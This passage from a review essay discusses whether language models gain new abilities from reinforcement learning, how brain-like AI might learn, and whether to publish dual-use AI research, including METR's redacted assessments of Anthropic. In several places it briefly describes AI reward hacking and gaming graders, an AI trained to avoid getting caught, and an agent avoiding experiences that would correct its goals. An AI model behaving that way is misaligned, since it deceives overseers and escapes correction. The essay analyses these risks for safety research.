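More recent tests make the weakness look less permanent. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 programming problems that the top models solved perfectly in Python and JavaScript. In five esoteric languages, scores ranged from 0% to 11%, and adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then let models save files, run their programs and submit up to three answers per problem. With these tools, GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of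 the Brainfuck problems, up from 2.5% with the instructions alone.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often succeeded by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. On one problem, a 1,884-character program written directly by Opus failed, while a 24,500-character one generated from Python passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems and Opus 27. The models did rely heavily on what was familiar, as Han and colleagues suspected, but knowing Python helped them produce Brainfuck. A programmer learning Brainfuck would probably do much the same.

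Han and colleagues also compared the two orders of training in Go on a 9-by-9 board. One agent learned from reward alone, while others first imitated games by 100 top players and then went through RL with a KL penalty, weighted by β. The reward-only agent won 66% of its games against the version with β = 0.1 and 92% against the version with β = 0.5. This is good evidence that a strong penalty holds a learner back, but weaker evidence that imitation does. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could play equally well. They argue that language models need the penalty to avoid drifting into high-scoring gibberish. That is a real danger with a learned reward model, but Yue and colleagues, among others, have run RL with rewards from automatic checks and no penalty.

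In a third experiment, a small Qwen model had to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. RL alone raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%. When the model first imitated answers without reasoning steps and then had RL, it scored 100% on the training problems but only 80% on the test. It had learned to answer immediately, so it produced no reasoning steps for RL to strengthen. Both versions had ordinary pretraining, so the result concerns the later imitation of answers without reasoning steps. Gandhi and colleagues found that imitating solutions that include reasoning steps could make RL much more effective.

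Starting training with reward would also bring back the exploration problem. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, a random policy produces a particular four-token answer about once in 2.6 × 10¹⁸ attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for a vocabulary of ten symbols. Han and colleagues therefore suggest training first on invented games that use few symbols, then moving the trained middle layers into a language model. They admit that badly chosen games could trap a model just as text can, and that RL at this scale may cost too much.

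Developers can also mix the two stages. In *RLP* (2025), a model writes a short line of reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text. Its reward is

log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log p(next token | text).

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Using this method late in pretraining raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score by 19% on eight mathematics and science tests. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes pretraining, fine-tuning and RL within one framework based on likelihood. The simplest form of RL with rewards of 0 and 1 makes the same update as imitation, but only on the model's own successful answers.

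So the order of prediction and reward is a choice, and language models could become more like brains in this respect. But RLP still takes its text from a fixed collection. Its reward affects how the model thinks about a document but not which document comes next, whereas a child's rewards help determine what the child sees.

### Learning to drive

Byrnes uses driving to show how powerful brain-like learning is. The human brain evolved long before cars existed, yet a person can learn to drive with a little instruction and a week of practice. By Byrnes's count, getting an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

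Several people objected that most of the learning happens before the first driving lesson. Suppose a 17-year-old needs 30 hours of practice. They have already been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, during which they have learned to judge distances, steer a bicycle and guess what pedestrians will do, and have probably spent many hours as a passenger. Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at a conservative two updates per second. At that rate, 30 hours of practice would involve about 216,000 updates, less than 0.02% of the total.

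Evolution also contributed by shaping human vision and movement. Over more than a century, people have redesigned cars, signs and traffic rules to suit human drivers. According to one reply, early motorists did things that would make a self-driving company redesign its software, even though they were experienced adults. According to another, a newcomer to Britain who speaks no English would have to learn English or Welsh before passing the theory test, a requirement unrelated to their brain's reward function.

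Byrnes's comparison also sets the time a finished learner needs to learn a skill against the time it takes to build a learner. The closest human counterpart to the 15 years of engineering is evolution. The counterpart to the week of practice is the amount of driving data that an already capable AI needs to learn a new vehicle or city. Byrnes could fairly reply that this is why a brain-like learner would be so valuable, since once built, it could learn each new skill quickly, as people learn to drive on motorways that evolution didn't prepare them for. But the example shows only that people have an excellent general prior for driving, not how much of that prior came from reward.

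### Which conclusions carry over to AI

Byrnes warns that the mostly good behaviour of today's language models is little evidence of how an AI that learns everything from reward would behave. This conclusion holds up well. If human habits enter a model through human text, an AI with no such text would have to get its kindness from somewhere else. The argument doesn't depend on how children learn grammar. It applies less strongly to a language model that has had a lot of RL, because the text still influences the model somewhat.

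Such an AI would not necessarily be ruthless, since people also learn from reward and are often kind. Byrnes attributes this kindness to an inborn reward function that might take only dozens or hundreds of lines of code to write. But nobody knows what those lines are, so the human example shows at most that a suitable reward function exists.

Developers can't assume that RL from human feedback would work as well in a brain-like AI as it does in a language model. In a language model, it slightly adjusts a policy that is already capable. If the training is too strong, the model starts producing nonsense that the reward model scores highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. In a brain-like AI, reward would have to build nearly all the behaviour, so gentle training would leave the AI incompetent. Byrnes expects that strong training against the same kind of reward model would teach it to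 avoid getting caught.

Arguments from evolution apply less well to AI. Some researchers expect AI training to miss its target, as evolution did with reproductive success. Byrnes points out that evolution shaped human desires in two steps, by shaping inborn drives that then shaped what people learned to want. Developers who write the reward function themselves remove one of these steps, though another reply notes that they would add a step back if they let a training process produce the reward function.

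A brain also keeps learning throughout life, while developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it. If an agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun continued to learn, it would soon find that running past it no longer earned a reward. Byrnes therefore thinks mistaken goals matter mainly when such an agent takes an action that can't be undone or deliberately avoids the experience that would change it. Continued learning also means that an AI that was safe when its developers tested it may become unsafe later.

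### What to measure

Byrnes doubts that language models can match this kind of lifelong learning. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes testing this by training a model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. With its parameters fixed, it would have to make sense of the whole subject again for every token it wrote, and the subject has more layers of ideas than the network can work through in one pass.

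Critics reply that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them later, and that RL could make it better at this, though one concedes that current models are bad at it. The Brainfuck results give the critics some support, since the agents improved through feedback and saved code while their parameters stayed the same. That support is limited because the problems were familiar and the training data included a little code in these languages.

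The test would be more informative with three versions of the model. The first would have the textbooks only in its prompt. The second would also have them in its prompt, but would already have had RL on learning other subjects from textbooks. The third would be trained directly on the linear algebra textbooks. If the second did as well as the third, fixed parameters would not be the obstacle Byrnes expects. Removing linear algebra from all of physics and statistics would be very hard, so an invented branch of mathematics might work better.

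Researchers could investigate the dispute about imitation by letting young children hear two unfamiliar accents for the same number of hours, one from a puppet they like and one from a puppet they dislike. If Byrnes's account is right, the children should come to understand both accents equally well but mostly copy the one they like. If they copied both equally, that would be evidence for absorption.

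An experiment with three language models could test the effect of reward on attention. The first model would choose which documents to read next and earn reward for its progress on a set of problems. The second would read the same documents in the same order but receive no reward, and the third would read a random selection of the same total length. Any advantage of the second model over the third would come from the choice of documents, and any advantage of the first over the second would come from the reward's direct effect on the network.

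## Whether publishing this knowledge does more good than harm

Anyone who runs the experiments proposed so far will have to decide whether to publish the results. Suppose researchers work out how often the chest learner must stumble on a trick before RL makes it routine. A safety team could use the figure to check whether a planned run would teach the learner to press the lid sensor instead of opening the chest. A company could use it to avoid paying for runs that would fail. Someone could also use it to train a learner to break into other people's chests.

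Dual-use knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends. The usual examples come from biology and nuclear physics, where the harmful use is a weapon. In AI, an ordinary improvement such as a cheaper training method harms nobody by itself, but if developers don't yet know how to keep very capable models safe, it leaves them less time to find out. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. This definition includes unintended harm from technical progress.

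### Who gains from each finding

| Finding | Use for safety | Use for capability | Harmful use | Who probably gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast of whether an RL run will succeed | Warns that a run may make cheating routine | Saves money on failed runs | Makes training for a harmful purpose cheaper | Developers of every kind |
| Documents that shift a model's alignment prior | Lead a model to choose well more often | Almost none | Lead a model to choose badly more often | Developers who want a safer model |
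| The values a reward model inherits | Lets outsiders check what an assistant learned from | Helps in choosing a starting model | Helps someone slant an assistant unnoticed | Users and outside auditors |
| A working account of the brain's reward function | Might show how to build an AI that cares about people | Supplies drives that a brain-like AI needs to learn | Might help people manipulate human desires | Depends on the part explained |

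The forecast is the most useful for improving capability. At the odds measured in the chest game, a developer who chose runs with 80 expected successful groups over equally costly runs with 10 would pay for about 1.1 runs per success instead of 10. A careless developer would save as much as a careful one. The forecast helps safety only if someone applies it to unwanted behaviour, and they have to know which behaviour to count.

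Documents about AI behavior are easier to classify as helpful or harmful. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI improved a base model's choices far more than documents about badly behaved AI worsened them. The good documents did not improve general ability, so a developer interested only in capability has no reason to use them.

Publishing the values a reward model has inherited mostly helps people outside the company that built it, since its developers can test for those values themselves. The studies that found "freedom" and "love" at the top of different rankings used reward models that developers had released.

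The fourth finding contains several kinds of knowledge. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts inborn drives into three groups: those any brain-like AI would need to become intelligent, such as curiosity; other human drives, such as those behind compassion and guilt; and drives a programmer might invent, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. Explaining how curiosity works would bring brain-like AI closer. Explaining how compassion works might make such AI kinder without making it more capable, because, as Byrnes points out, high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well without some of the usual social instincts.

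### The case for publishing

Outsiders can check a developer's claims only if the developer publishes enough for them to test. Much of the evidence on whether RL builds new abilities comes from people who tested other people's models. Wu and colleagues, for example, were able to run ProRL themselves and showed that it had lost more problems than it gained. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a 2023 summary of research on RL from human feedback, similarly argues that disclosing how companies train their models would give them a stronger incentive to reduce risks, suggest ways for outsiders to hold them to account and help safety researchers follow technical progress.

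Secrecy may also achieve little if the people it is meant to stop already have the knowledge or can work it out. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI held back the larger versions in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students then replicated the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

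Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He cites an essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argued that access to secrets brings status and power to those who have it. Kantrowitz also thought that a country would be militarily stronger if it did its research openly in peacetime, even if its rivals did not.

However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security, where conditions favour openness. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and an automatic update then protects most users. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. AI misuse often exploits social habits that are just as hard to change. For example, criminals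 have exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out the wider benefits of open science, so publishing a finding could make misuse worse and still do more good than harm.

### The case for withholding

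A team can wait to publish a finding, but it cannot make the finding secret again after publishing it. This favors caution when nobody can tell what the finding will lead to.

The argument holds even if leading laboratories already have this knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it. A leading laboratory may already forecast its RL runs, and a hobbyist cannot afford any. A company with many processors but few experienced researchers would gain the most, and it may also have few people working on safety.

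The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, put this caution into practice. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), it announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to resolve basic confusions about how to build an AI that reliably pursues intended goals, and it could not predict whether the answers would also make AI more capable.

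MIRI illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation. It makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed up ordinary calculation, so someone who discovered it could safely tell everyone. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering methods that do. MIRI thought its own work might turn out to be like either one.

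MIRI also believed that secrecy would help its researchers think. Some reported that they avoided ideas when they had not had time to consider the consequences, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. MIRI expected secrecy to speed up its work significantly overall, but acknowledged that recruiting researchers, raising money and getting useful criticism from outside would be harder.

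Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's secrecy policy would be useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. That has been hard to do, because secrecy leaves outsiders with little to judge the policy by. MIRI later made policy and communications its main focus, but that does not show whether secrecy had helped or hindered its research.

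### A safety method that became a product

RL from human feedback is a better test, because researchers developed it partly for safety and published it, and it later became part of ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, first author of a 2017 paper on the method, stands by the decision to work on it from 2017 to 2020, but rejects the idea that any progress on the method is automatically progress on alignment.

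In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that the method was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic thought that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations, and that somebody else would probably have developed the method anyway. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI was believed to have built ChatGPT. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had made a strong case against it.

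The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly in early 2023. Another commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone. If that guess is right, imitation would look like a poor substitute.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they had agreed that $10 billion was perhaps 2% to 5% of AI investment that year. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward AI with general human-level abilities by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16. The critic credited RL from human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. These guesses are about the effect of releasing a product rather than publishing research, and they leave out the benefit to safety. Christiano's own doubts were about that benefit, because most of the safety methods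 meant to build on RL from human feedback worked poorly until models were much larger than he had expected, so researchers could perhaps have waited.

This disagreement is partly about whether "someone else would have done it" is a good excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should set aside the possibility that another group will soon publish the same result, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each group can justify publishing by saying that the others will. By this standard, the critic has a point about Schulman, since a norm against such work might have influenced several of the people who would have replaced Christiano. Such a norm would have had less influence on companies that did not share their concerns.

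### Releasing the parts that help safety most

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a new idea is most valuable to strong researchers who had nearly found it themselves, code to people who could not have written it, and a trained model to people who could not afford the training. A team can therefore report a reward model's bias, with enough evidence for others to check, without releasing a tool that exploits it.

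Shevlane and Dafoe add that when harm comes from carelessness, researchers may be able to fix a technology before they publish it. Someone who finds a cheaper way to run RL could first test whether it makes models follow their graders more closely and, if so, publish a remedy with the method. This would do little to stop a hostile user, who could leave the remedy out.

Selective publication can also guide which research people do first. Byrnes thinks researchers could plausibly understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build a brain-like AI within a decade or two, although it may take longer. Such an AI would have human social instincts only if someone worked out how they function and persuaded developers to include them. Yet in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that almost nobody at the intersection of neuroscience and AI studies the reward function,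 and that a 300-page RL textbook probably has only a few paragraphs on it.

Byrnes presents this as a call for more work on rewards, not as a rule about which part to understand first, but it has implications for the order. If researchers understand the learning algorithms first, developers could build a capable brain-like AI before anyone knows what would make it care about people. A supporter of selective publication could therefore share work on compassion freely and be slower to publish improvements to the learning algorithm. Separating the two would be hard because an account of how the brain rewards kindness may also explain how its rewards train the cortex.

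Publishing selectively depends on predicting how people will use a finding, and both MIRI's analogies and the history of RL from human feedback suggest that such predictions are unreliable. The people making them may also be biased. Bostrom points out that scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, and suggests that anyone who takes these hazards seriously might involve outsiders in the decision.

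Leaving out details may not be enough either. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can help others repeat it, and that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to its value. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### What developers and universities release

In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the internal data it saw, which covered pretraining, RL, the computation spent on each, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the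 acceleration.

Readers cannot see most of the reasons for this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

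Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to share evidence about misbehaving models than about how quickly they can build new ones.

The public version of a safety report can also sound more certain than the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk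 Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who read only the public version would have had trouble seeing how close the judgment was.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to give it the full report or the missing information. White (2026) accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and calls the decision a trade-off that the company is still assessing. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report, and thinks the US Congress should demand to see the unredacted version.

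White's letter describes the missing information as both commercially sensitive and likely to speed up other developers. A company with no concern for safety would also want to keep such information from its rivals, so the redactions are poor evidence of motive. Confidential access for an evaluator such as METR is still much better than a company's unsupported word. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas published evidence would let them form their own.

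Academic groups often release far more. Tice and colleagues, for example, have shared their models, data and tests. They generated nearly 15 million documents, and each pretraining run used about 20,000 hours of time on a high-end processor. Few university groups could repeat this work, but many could test the finished models, for example by giving them the long RL training that the original study lacked and checking whether the good behaviour lasted.

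### The facts that would settle it

The case for publishing is strongest if laboratories already know most of what outsiders might publish. Anthropic had forecasts for a future model to show METR, so at least one leading developer already predicts some training results. If its stated reason for the redactions is sincere, Anthropic believes its rivals lack some of what it knows, so laboratories may differ in how much they already know. Even a company that forecasts its training runs may not know where its reward model's values came from, because a commercial reason to forecast is not a reason to investigate values.

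The evidence on how long secrecy lasts is mixed. The students replicated GPT-2 within about eight months of OpenAI's announcement. By contrast, the 2017 paper on RL from human feedback had been public for five years when ChatGPT appeared. According to Christiano's critic, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built the necessary training system by then was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. A published method can therefore go largely unused until someone demonstrates its value. Bostrom suggests that, in a military contest, secrets may leak faster as the leader's advantage grows. If that holds for AI, extra secret progress might extend a lead by less than expected while still bringing dangerous capabilities closer.

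To measure this better, laboratories and academic groups could deposit dated, encrypted summaries of unpublished findings with a trusted third party and open them after three years. Comparing the summaries and their dates would show how often several groups had found the same thing and how long the first had known it before the others.

It is also uncertain whether defenders benefit first. The evidence is strongest for the alignment documents, although it comes from multiple-choice scenarios, and in some versions the effect of the bad documents outlasted later training. For inherited values, developers and users can learn from publication about a problem they may not have noticed, and developers can respond with different training comparisons or another starting model. Attackers can learn from it too, because the high-scoring answers that revealed the biases are also what someone trying to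 fool the reward model would want. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with a detector of machine-written news, whose developers found that the articles it failed to catch were harder to detect afterwards.

The case that publication helps defenders first is weakest for forecasts of RL runs, because every developer can use them immediately. Evaluators would also need them to warn that a planned run could make a dangerous behaviour routine. Researchers could publish evidence that the forecasts work, but share detailed measurements for dangerous behaviours only with evaluators who have access to the models. Those evaluators could then publish how often their warnings were right without releasing the measurements.
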